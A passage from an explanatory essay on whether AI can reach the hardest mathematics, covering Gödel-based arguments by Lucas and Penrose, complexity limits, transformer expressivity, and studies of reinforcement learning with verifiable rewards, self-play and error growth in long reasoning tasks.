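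Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion. Peter Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, explains that Gödel thought he had established only that either no machine can match an idealised human mind in mathematics, or there are mathematical truths that no human mind could prove. Gödel believed that no machine could match the mind, but did not think he could prove it. Koellner restates the debate in a formal system whose assumptions strongly favour Lucas's side. For example, the idealised mind knows every truth of elementary logic, including those with more symbols than particles in the observable universe. Gödel's either-or claim is provable in this system, but no argument in it can show that the mind surpasses every machine.

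Even if Lucas were right, his argument would give little reason to expect AI to plateau below the hardest research problems. He concedes that the question the machine cannot answer is "niggling, even trivial". He also accepts that engineers could build a machine to reproduce any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, but not a single machine that reproduces all of it. So for any theorem that a person could prove, his argument allows for a machine that proves it too.

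### Penrose's later argument

The physicist Roger Penrose revived Lucas's argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he added a version that avoids the weak point, because nobody has to examine F and see that it is consistent. Chalmers summarises it roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that some formal system F captures all my powers of mathematical reasoning, or "I am F" for short.
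2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So if I am F, then F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with "I am F" as an extra axiom.
3. A sound system is consistent, so G(F′) is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove G(F′).
5. But I have just worked out G(F′) using only my own reasoning and the assumption that I am F. F′ contains both, so it should be able to prove G(F′).
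6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, whichever system F is.

Chalmers takes this argument seriously, but he locates the error in the claim "I know that my reasoning is sound". He shows that this claim alone leads to a contradiction. Gödel's method can produce a sentence H that is equivalent to "I do not believe H". If I believed H, it would be false, and my reasoning would be unsound. Since I know that my reasoning is sound, I conclude that I don't believe H. But H is equivalent to that conclusion, so I now believe H. The derivation requires the reasoner to do arithmetic, draw simple inferences and keep track of its own beliefs, but it doesn't require the reasoner to be a machine. A noncomputable mind would run into the same contradiction, so Penrose cannot blame his own contradiction on the assumption that the mind is a formal system.

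Penrose (1996) replied that his argument requires soundness only for statements that a particular computation never stops. Goldbach's conjecture is one such statement, because it amounts to the claim that a search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes would never stop. H is not a statement of this kind, so Chalmers's paradox does not arise when the claim of soundness is restricted in this way.

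Later work by logicians has found problems with Penrose's argument. Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018) finds that the argument needs notions of truth and provability that apply to statements about truth and provability. In a natural formal system for such notions, Penrose's argument is invalid, and neither half of Gödel's either-or claim can be proved or refuted. Johannes Stern, in *Penrose’s New Argument and Paradox*, shows that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formalisation of the argument. He also finds a reasonable theory in which Penrose's overall strategy works, but he considers the resulting argument intuitively implausible. These results leave Penrose without a proof that the mind is not a machine, though they do not prove that it is one.

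Penrose also finds it very implausible that natural selection, or deliberate AI construction, could have produced an algorithm capable of all the subtle mathematics that people can do, since such mathematics played no part in our ancestors' survival. This doubt was reasonable in 1996. It is weaker now that training, rather than hand-written rules, has produced networks that can settle famous open problems without human help, such as the Erdős unit distance conjecture. These networks show that a general training procedure can produce deep mathematical ability, though not that an algorithm could capture everything in human mathematics.

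### The cost of searching for proofs

Even if a machine could in principle prove every theorem, finding the proof might take too long. Suppose someone asks whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols in a given formal system. A computer can check such a proof quickly, so the question belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has evidence that can be checked quickly. Finding a proof looks much harder. If the system uses ten symbols, there are 10ⁿ strings of length n to try.

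This question is also as hard as any in NP, because any 3-SAT problem can be rewritten as a question about whether some statement has a short proof. If P = NP, a single fast method would find a proof for every statement that has a short one. If P ≠ NP, every fast method fails on infinitely many such statements.

P ≠ NP concerns only the worst cases. It does not identify the statements on which a given method fails, and these might be artificial ones that no mathematician would care about. In practice, programs often solve very large 3-SAT problems quickly.

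P ≠ NP would constrain brains as much as computers. A mathematician looking for a proof faces the same 10ⁿ strings and has less time to try them. Mathematicians sometimes find long proofs through intuition, but that intuition must be exploiting some structure that makes the problem easier than the worst case. P ≠ NP does not prevent a machine from exploiting the same structure. It would be a limit specific to AI only if brains did something no computer can efficiently imitate, which is close to Penrose's claim.

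Maissam Barkeshli, Michael Douglas and Michael Freedman (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* that people and AI are both physical, so any model of how they discover mathematics has to include limits on computation. They use a deliberately silly example to show how fast the possibilities multiply. Start with k statements, and at each step join every pair from the previous step with "and". The number of statements grows roughly as k, k², k⁴, k⁸, reaching k^(2ʲ) after j steps. They suggest that people will therefore always have untouched directions to explore. That may well be true, but AI could still be able to explore a direction it has not yet explored.

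The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a stronger assumption about the same kind of search, namely that 3-SAT takes exponential time. As recently as 2024, the computer scientist Paul Beame, in his *CSE 599I Course Notes*, called exponential difficulty a reasonable conjecture. After AI refuted the hypothesis with a faster algorithm, Fortnow's post on Computational Complexity gave the new running time as about

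2^O(n log log n / √log n)

where O hides a constant factor. This still outgrows every fixed power of n, so P ≠ NP may be true.

The refutation leaves many results that assumed the hypothesis without support. One was that finding the largest clique in a network of n points, the largest set of points all directly connected to one another, takes time exponential in n. Fortnow also mentions a consequence that Bernardo Subercaseaux observed, which bears directly on searching for proofs. If a standard theoretical computer can check a candidate answer in T steps, it can search for one in 2^O(T(log log T)³/√log T) steps. For large enough T, this is faster than trying every possibility.

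But "large enough" is far beyond anything practical. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider used OpenAI's own parameters to calculate how large an input must be before its algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. Even the version that achieves the best bound does so only for inputs with at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which no computer could store. The refutation therefore doesn't yet make any real proof easier to find. It does show that a widely used assumption about the limits of computation can be wrong, and P ≠ NP is also an unproved assumption.

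### What a transformer can compute

Other results concern the transformer, the network design behind essentially all of today's LLMs. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives every position in the text a weighted average of information from other positions, and the layer then transforms the result. Each layer processes all positions in parallel, so a longer input gets more total computation but no more sequential steps.

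A transformer's fixed number of layers limits what it can compute in a single pass. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Phokion Kolaitis and Rik Sengupta, 2026) surveys theorems that compare transformers with circuits of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates can solve when their depth is fixed and their size grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A MAJORITY gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Under standard assumptions, such a circuit can imitate each layer of a transformer, using MAJORITY gates to compute the averages. Because the number of layers is fixed, the combined circuit also has a fixed depth, so one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰.

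TC⁰ includes multiplication, division and sorting, but probably not tasks that require a long chain of dependent steps. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives the example of deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. Such tasks might still be in TC⁰, because nobody has proved that it is smaller than the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length.

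The restriction largely disappears when the model writes out intermediate steps. Each new token joins the input for the next pass, so the computation gets deeper as the text gets longer. The table gives the main results Kolaitis and Sengupta list for an input of length n, assuming the network stores numbers with about log n bits of precision.

| Intermediate tokens | Type of attention | What the transformer can compute |
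|---|---|---|
| None | Softmax | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Softmax | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Averaging | Only problems solvable in about n² steps |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Averaging | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Softmax | Anything a computer can compute |

Researchers prove the positive results by showing how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The transformer has no tape, but its own text can serve as a record of every move and symbol written. To read the tape, it adds up the past moves to get the machine's current position, then looks up the symbol last written there.

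The theorems depend on several idealisations. They allow inputs of any length, whereas real models have a maximum. Some assume "averaging" attention, which considers only the positions with the highest scores and is mainly a theoretical convenience. Developers use softmax attention instead. If numerical precision stays constant as the input grows, a single pass cannot determine whether most of a long string of bits are 1s.

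The single-pass limit applies only to a model that has to answer immediately. It doesn't apply to people, who can take as many steps as they need with pen and paper. Today's systems write pages of reasoning before they answer, and as agents they can also write programs and run them on an ordinary computer.

The theorems leave open whether training produces a model that uses this power. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) explains that if no transformer of a certain kind can solve a problem, no amount of training will teach one to solve it. But a proof that some setting of the parameters would solve the problem doesn't guarantee that training will find that setting. Models do make mistakes on long puzzles, and these theorems cannot show whether better training would eliminate those mistakes.

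## Whether training on human work and checkable answers sets a limit

A transformer that writes out its steps can in principle solve a very wide range of problems, but only if training finds the right parameters. Developers train a model first to predict human text and then to produce answers that pass an automatic check. There are reasons to suspect that neither stage finds the parameters needed to solve the hardest problems.

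### Learning by imitation

The argument about the first stage is that a model trained to predict human text can do no better than the best writers it learns from. Training adjusts the network to match what people write, including their mistakes, so a network that matched perfectly would write just as they do.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version of this. Suppose that k experts answer questions, and that expert i gives answer y to question x with probability fᵢ(y|x). A model that learned perfectly from all their answers would give y with the average probability

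f(y|x) = (f₁(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)) / k

The model's expected score is then the average of the experts' scores, which cannot exceed the best expert's score.

The proof assumes that the model picks answers at random with the probabilities it has learned. But developers can lower the model's "temperature", which makes it favour its most probable answers. Suppose every expert is right 60% of the time and otherwise makes a random mistake. A model that copies their probabilities is also right 60% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it is almost always right, because it gives the experts' most common answer, which is the right one.

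A model trained on many experts' answers can also combine their knowledge when it is sampled at low temperature, which favors its most probable answers. If each expert knows one subject and guesses at random in the others, the guesses are spread over many wrong answers, while the expert who knows the subject makes the right answer more probable. The model can then answer correctly in every subject, which no single expert can do.

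Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained small transformers on games from the online server Lichess, using only players rated below a cap. The models saw the moves and result of each game, but not the rules. At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, but a model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. This is probably because weak players make varied mistakes, which cancel out when the model picks the most likely move, while stronger players' moves are more alike, so the mistakes they share remain.

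This kind of averaging does little for open problems, because nobody has yet given the right answer. Zhang and colleagues stress that they found evidence only of errors being removed, not of new abstract reasoning. Pooling is more relevant to research, because a proof may need a theorem from one field and a technique from another, and few people know both.

Another problem with the imitation argument is that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. An author can choose two large primes, multiply them, and write down the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes from the product, a model has to factor the number, which the author never had to do. Perfect prediction would therefore require abilities the authors lack. This shows only that the goal of prediction does not rule out such abilities, not that imitation produces them, since real models are far from perfect predictors.

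### Learning from checked answers

The second stage does not depend on what people would have written. Its method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), repeats four steps:

1. The model makes a group of attempts at one problem, often 8 or 16.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
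3. The training program calculates each attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. The program adjusts the parameters to make attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

If two attempts out of eight succeed, for example, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so training makes the model more likely to use the two approaches that worked.

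If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, work out how often a group is useful. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts contains both a success and a failure with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ

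The training signal is strongest when the model solves a problem half the time, and it falls towards zero as the problem gets harder. Suppose the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and trains on groups of 16 attempts. The chance that a group contains any success is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%, so on average the model learns from only one group in 63. If the model solved the problem once in ten attempts, that chance would be about 81%.

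A language model gives every possible text some tiny probability, so its success rate is never exactly zero, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has no absolute ceiling. But random typing would also produce a proof eventually, so a nonzero success rate is not enough in practice. The model has to succeed often enough for training to find the successes.

All-or-nothing rewards also give no credit for partial progress. Claude's failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in August produced a much better bound in a related problem, but a checker that accepted only a proof of the hypothesis would have scored the attempt zero. A mathematician would have learned something from the same failure. The lack of a training signal from partial progress is therefore a plausible limit specific to AI, unless developers find ways around it.

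### Measuring what a model can reach

To test whether RLVR makes new problems solvable, researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. For a problem with success rate p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Since p is unknown, they make n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. For example, if one of 256 attempts is correct, pass@16 is 16/256, or about 6%. Researchers then average the results over all problems in the test.

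Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@k for large k shows which problems the model can solve given many tries, and researchers often treat pass@256 as a measure of the model's "reasoning boundary". The measure is approximate. Cai and colleagues calculate that, at 95% confidence, a model that fails all 256 attempts at a problem could still have a success rate of up to about 1.2% on it.

### The evidence for a ceiling

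*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) brought prominence to the claim that RLVR cannot take a model beyond its starting point. For mathematics, the paper compared base models, which had been through only the first stage of training, with the same models after RLVR. The models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The tests ranged from school word problems to the AIME, a difficult American high-school competition, with up to 1,024 attempts (k) per problem.

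RLVR made the models much more accurate on a single attempt. As k grew, however, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. One run with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model shows the two measures moving in opposite directions on olympiad-level problems from a collection called Omni-MATH:

| RLVR training steps | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
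| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 and its RLVR-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Some of these successes might have been lucky guesses, since the checker looks only at the final answer. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems and found that most of these problems had at least one solution with valid reasoning. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

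Researchers concluded that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, without adding new ones. If this were true in general, RLVR could not take a model past the limit set by imitating human work.

However, pass@k rose for every k when developers trained a Qwen2.5 model on solutions written by a stronger model, a technique called distillation. So the network could gain new abilities that RLVR had failed to produce. Yue and colleagues also found that increasing the group size from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly, and they left open whether the RLVR-trained model would eventually overtake the base model with much more training.

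### Why RLVR can lose solutions

RLVR can remove solutions that the base model could already find, as well as fail to add new ones. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model solves in fewer than 10% of attempts but has a reasonable chance of solving within 256. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains no success 92% of the time. A group with no success does not directly change how the model approaches that problem. But the model uses the same parameters for all problems, and training on easier ones makes its answers less varied, so a rare correct approach can disappear before any group includes it.

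Zhou's remedy first gives the base model eight attempts at each problem. If any succeed, training proceeds as usual. If none do, the program penalises the model for departing from the base model's behaviour on that problem. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised pass@1 from 25.1% under ordinary GRPO to 29.0%, and pass@256 from 68.3% to 73.0%. In a separate set of 3,000 problems, the number of rarely solved problems that the model lost the ability to solve fell from 654 to 91.

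There are reasons to doubt these figures. The first of Zhou's three ordinary GRPO runs has exactly the same four pass@1 and pass@256 scores as Yue and colleagues' run, although one lasted 1,000 steps and the other 150. Zhou also gives an average of 201 lost problems across all categories, fewer than the 654 in one category, which is impossible if both counts cover the same set. These discrepancies don't affect the explanation of why small groups miss rare successes, which is simple arithmetic, but they make the size of the improvement less certain.

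Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reach a similar diagnosis. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its success rate is probably around one in eight, which puts pass@256 at almost 100%. Further training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it can still make the model's answers less varied. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 rounds through the same set of problems. Between the fifth round and the last, pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

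They also found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but the model stopped being able to solve a larger number of others. A fall in pass@256 therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing new. When Yuan and colleagues trained only on problems with no observed successes, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. Training on such problems can work because each failure is scored as −1. If the program doesn't subtract the group's mean score, this pushes the model away from wrong answers it has tried and so towards others.

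The model that training starts from also seems to matter. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) first trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, using data in which some digits were much more common than others. They then applied GRPO. Coverage shrank when they started from this network but not from random parameters. Practice on the rare digits raised pass@k at first, then lowered it as the network forgot the common ones. They found a similar trade-off in language models, where hard problems did most to expand the range of problems a model could solve, but long training on them damaged performance on easy ones. This could explain why some researchers see RLVR expand a model's abilities on unfamiliar tasks, where it has little to forget, while others see them shrink in mathematics.

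*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) changes how training updates the parameters to try to prevent the losses. At regular intervals, the program moves the parameters slightly in the direction that most harms performance, calculates what change would help from there, and applies that change to the original parameters. This favours parameter values where small changes barely affect the reward, and it slows the rate at which common solutions displace rare ones.

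The experiments used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and a Llama model with 1 billion, with answers sampled in groups of six. For the Qwen model, ordinary GRPO lost 6.3% of the test problems that the base model could solve within 256 attempts and gained 5.4%. Flat-RLVR lost 2.8% and gained 6.3%. Across both models and three versions of RLVR, Flat-RLVR raised average pass@256 by 1.2 to 3.4 points, while pass@1 barely changed. On programming problems, it recovered only part of what RLVR had lost. Pass@256 was 91.5% for the base model, 85.6% after GRPO and 89.6% after Flat-RLVR.

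Luck accounts for some of the gains and losses in all such counts. A model that solves a problem in 0.2% of attempts has about a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 256. If researchers tested that model twice this way, without changing it, they would record the problem as newly solved about a quarter of the time, and as lost equally often.

### Reaching new problems with a teacher

Preserving old solutions is easier than finding new ones. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) gave Qwen3-1.7B 64 attempts at each of 2,000 competition problems, and it failed every attempt on 147 of them. After 1,200 steps of training with ordinary GRPO, the model still failed all eight attempts on more than three-quarters of those 147.

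They then had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write step-by-step solutions, and showed parts of these to the smaller model as hints. The smaller model's pass@8 on the 147 problems was 2.2% without hints, 34.0% with the first quarter of the steps, and 85.4% with all of them. Hints can therefore make problems that provide almost no training signal useful for training.

Their training method gradually withdraws the hints. For each problem, the program picks a random hint length up to a maximum. When at least half of the attempts succeed with a shorter hint, that length becomes the new maximum, and the maximum never rises. Training on just 128 of these problems raised pass@256 on the AIME from 57.8% to 70.0%. Ordinary GRPO on the full 2,000 reached 60.0%.

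Cai and colleagues used a teacher more sparingly, with five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they sorted problems by how many attempts the model needed to solve them, up to 256. A teacher model wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 problems near the edge of the model's ability, and the model trained on those solutions and then with GRPO. The base models had failed a total of 538 test problems, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. After training, the models solved 226 of these.

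The size of this gain is also doubtful, because the base models scored surprisingly badly. Qwen3-8B solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on its first attempt, whereas Zhu and Han measured 23.2% for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. The test conditions probably lowered the larger model's score, and it might have solved some of the "new" problems under better conditions.

The table compares pass@256 before and after training in four of the studies that modified RLVR.

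| Study | Model | Test problems | Base (%) | Ordinary RLVR (%) | Modified RLVR (%) | Stronger teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou | Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH | 69.1 | 68.3 | 73.0 | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Five competition-style sets | 60.8 | 59.4 | 61.4 | No |
| Cai and colleagues | Average of five models | AIME 2024 and 2025, MATH500 | 49.0 | 48.5 | 58.8 | Yes |
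| Zhu and Han | Qwen3-1.7B | AIME | 57.8 | 60.0 | 70.0 | Yes |

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k. If so, the loss must occur on particular problems, because in all four studies the modified training raised both average pass@1 and average pass@k above the base model's.

The two largest gains in the table came with a stronger teacher. They show that the base model's boundary is not fixed, but the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to learn from. People could write the hints for problems they have already solved, but nobody can supply the first quarter of the solution to an open problem. A frontier system therefore has to find its own intermediate steps toward that solution.

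### What self-play in Go shows

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned first from human games and then through reinforcement learning. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and learned only by playing against itself. *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that AlphaGo Zero became stronger than AlphaGo and trained in days rather than weeks or months. AlphaZero then applied the same approach to chess and, as Zhang and colleagues note, far surpassed the best earlier chess programs.

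AlphaGo Zero's network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. Before each move, the program searches through possible continuations, which usually gives a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusts the network to better predict the move chosen by the search and the result of the game, which makes later searches stronger.

*Learning to Play* attributes the speed to the order in which self-play presents challenges. A beginner faces another beginner, and the opponent improves at the same rate as the player. Self-play also solves the problem of the missing signal, because two equal players each win about half their games, the success rate at which a group of attempts is most likely to be informative.

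AlphaGo Zero surpassed human Go players without any human games to imitate, which refutes the general claim that a learning system cannot surpass the people it learns from. Its success also shows that reinforcement learning can do more than select from behaviour a system already has.

The result in Go doesn't show that the same will happen in research. Yue and colleagues point out that a language model has vastly more possible outputs than a Go player has moves, so it cannot start from random behaviour and still earn rewards. It needs training on human text to produce anything sensible. But that training also steers it towards familiar kinds of answer, and answers that depart from them usually fail.

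Mathematics also lacks an opponent that adjusts to the player's level. The Hodge conjecture does not become easier for a weaker solver. Some systems imitate such an opponent by having one model set problems for another. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes two of them, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, in which both models start from the same base model and need no problems written by humans. It finds that such methods work remarkably well where a program can check the answers, including in formal theorem proving, and are harder to use where no program can.

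Keeping the problems at the right level is still difficult. When *SWE-growth* (2026) tested self-play in software repair, the model failed all four attempts on 47 of 63 tasks and learned nothing from them. *SWE-growth* had to use successful repairs by a stronger teacher to restore the training signal. *GASP* (2026) describes a more direct approach called SOAR, in which one model writes practice questions for another and is rewarded only if the second model then does better on a fixed set of hard problems. The first model doesn't need to know how to solve those problems, which makes this approach more promising for open problems, although a proof may require an intermediate step that neither model would think of.

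### From small models to frontier systems

Most of the evidence for a ceiling comes from models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, which answered competition problems in a single response. The systems that solved open problems in 2026 are much more capable, and many of them work as agents that test ideas and respond to the results. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training and repeated interaction with an environment might overcome the limits they found.

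Some evidence suggests that scale and training time matter. *Tool-R0* (2026), a study of self-play for models that use software tools, reports that weaker models stopped improving after a few rounds, while stronger ones improved more slowly but for longer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) summarises a study called ProRL, in which prolonged reinforcement learning kept expanding what a model could solve on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks, while gains levelled off on others. Neither finding shows how a frontier model would behave. However, a stronger base model solves more hard problems at least occasionally, so RLVR has successes to reinforce on more of them.

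Developers can also repeat the process by training a model's successor on the correct solutions that the model finds after many attempts. If the first model solved a problem once in 256 attempts, the second might solve it once in ten, which would bring harder problems within range of its own training. No one knows how many times developers can repeat this before the gains run out.

Even if the ceiling claim were true of frontier models, the disproof of the unit distance conjecture shows that it would imply little about their limits. No human text contained the disproof, because nobody had found one. If RLVR taught OpenAI's model nothing new, its base model could already have reached a solution that had eluded mathematicians for 80 years, so the ceiling set by imitation must be above at least one famous open problem. If the base model could not have reached it, later training or search took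 the system past its starting point. Pass@k tests on the base model could help show which is true, but the leading companies do not release the base models of their frontier systems.

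## How cost and error grow with difficulty

However well developers train a model, it has to search for the answer to a new problem, and that search might cost too much. Harder problems tend to need longer arguments, which give the model more chances to make a mistake, and rarer ideas, which take more attempts to find. If these two effects multiply, the cost could exceed any budget, and progress would stop at the level of difficulty where that happened.

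### The arithmetic of checking

If a model gets each step of an n-step argument right independently with probability p, the whole argument is right with probability pⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, a 200-step argument is right only about 13% of the time. If a checker examines only finished arguments, the model has to write seven or eight of them on average, or about 1,500 steps, to get a correct one. If the checker examines each step as the model writes it, the model repeats only the bad steps and writes about 202 steps on average (200/0.99).

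The gap is much larger when ideas are rare. Suppose a proof needs three ideas, and the model finds each one once in 10,000 attempts. If it can only check all three together, it needs about 10,000³, or a trillion, joint attempts. If it can check each idea separately, it needs about 30,000.

| Problem | Expected cost, checking only the finished answer | Expected cost, checking each part |
|---|---|---|
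| 200 steps, each right 99% of the time | 1,500 steps | 202 steps |
| 1,000 steps, each right 99% of the time | 23 million steps | 1,010 steps |
| Three ideas, each found once in 10,000 attempts | 1 trillion joint attempts | 30,000 attempts |
| 40 choices between two options, guessed at random | 44 trillion guesses | 80 guesses |

The last row is one case of a general result. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that guessing an answer made of D choices takes 2ᴰ × D calls to the model if the checker sees only complete answers, and 2D calls if it checks each choice. The number of calls grows exponentially with D in the first case but only linearly in the second, so the length of an argument matters less than whether the searcher can recognise partial progress.

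A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it leads towards a proof, so a model could write valid steps forever without proving the theorem. Botta and colleagues assume a far more powerful checker, which accepts a partial answer only if some continuation would complete it. With it, a program could find a 10,000-symbol proof in an alphabet of 100 symbols with at most a million checks, by trying every possible symbol at each position. Nobody has a checker like this for mathematics, and building one would be about as hard as finding the proofs.

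A searcher can have an imperfect sense of whether a partial result is promising. Mathematicians acquire this through experience, and AlphaGo Zero acquired something similar for Go when it learned to estimate who was winning in the middle of a game. This sense could greatly reduce the number of attempts a search needs. Gowers's measure of difficulty counts a hint of k bits as 2ᵏ attempts. Three ideas that each turn up once in 10,000 attempts amount to about 40 bits of hints, or about a trillion attempts, if they must all be found together. Someone who can confirm each idea separately needs only about 13 bits at a time, or about 30,000 attempts in total.

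Even an unreliable checker can help a great deal. If it misses one in ten bad steps but never rejects a good one, the 200-step argument succeeds about 82% of the time instead of 13%. However, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, find that small errors in a learned checker can grow into catastrophic failures over a long piece of text. They prove that letting the model sometimes erase recent steps makes the search more robust to these errors.

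### Apple's puzzles

In 2025 the best-known evidence for a ceiling of this kind came from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models on four puzzles that researchers can enlarge without changing the rules:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
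- **Checker Jumping:** swap n red and n blue checkers along a line, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing:** take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On small puzzles, models that answered directly did as well as or better than models that reasoned at length first. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, which varied with the model and the puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero for both kinds of model. The reasoning models also began to write less as the puzzles approached that size, although they were well below their output limits. Giving them the solution algorithm barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues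 suggested that current methods might be running into fundamental barriers.

Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) raised several objections. Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because a boat for three cannot take six or more pairs across. On large Tower of Hanoi puzzles, the full list of moves exceeded the models' output limits, and some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a program to print the moves for 15 disks, the models usually wrote a correct one, though there were only a few trials.

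Apple's researchers then dropped the impossible River Crossing puzzles and all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that output limits could not explain most of the failures. The eight-disk puzzle takes 255 moves, but models typically made their first mistake at about move 40. Models also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

A replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025), found that each side was partly right. Gemini 2.5 Pro still began to fail at Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when it was asked for only a few moves at a time so that length was no longer an obstacle. In River Crossing, however, the size of a puzzle was a poor guide to its difficulty. The model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, while the hardest cases had only four or five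 pairs and a boat for three, because very few sequences of moves work.

### Why accuracy can collapse

A model's accuracy can drop suddenly even if the way it reasons stays the same. In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve the puzzle 77% of the time with eight disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve.

Real errors are not independent, however. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that the pⁿ formula fits poorly. They propose that small errors in the attention mechanism add up over the length of a task, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy depends on the task's length c, a noise rate r and the number of directions in which an error can plausibly go. With two such directions, it simplifies to

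accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. If errors were independent, the score at length 50 would imply 93% at length 200. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing lists, with three models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in most cases and failed completely in one. They offer the formula as an alternative to the view that reasoning collapses.

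If small errors cause the collapse, correcting them should prevent it, and for the Tower of Hanoi it did. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. The system called the model separately for each move, giving it only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. It sampled answers until one had appeared three more times than any other, discarding those that were too long or badly formatted. It solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error.

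Voting replaces the checker here. If the model is right with probability p and its wrong answers all agree, the right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

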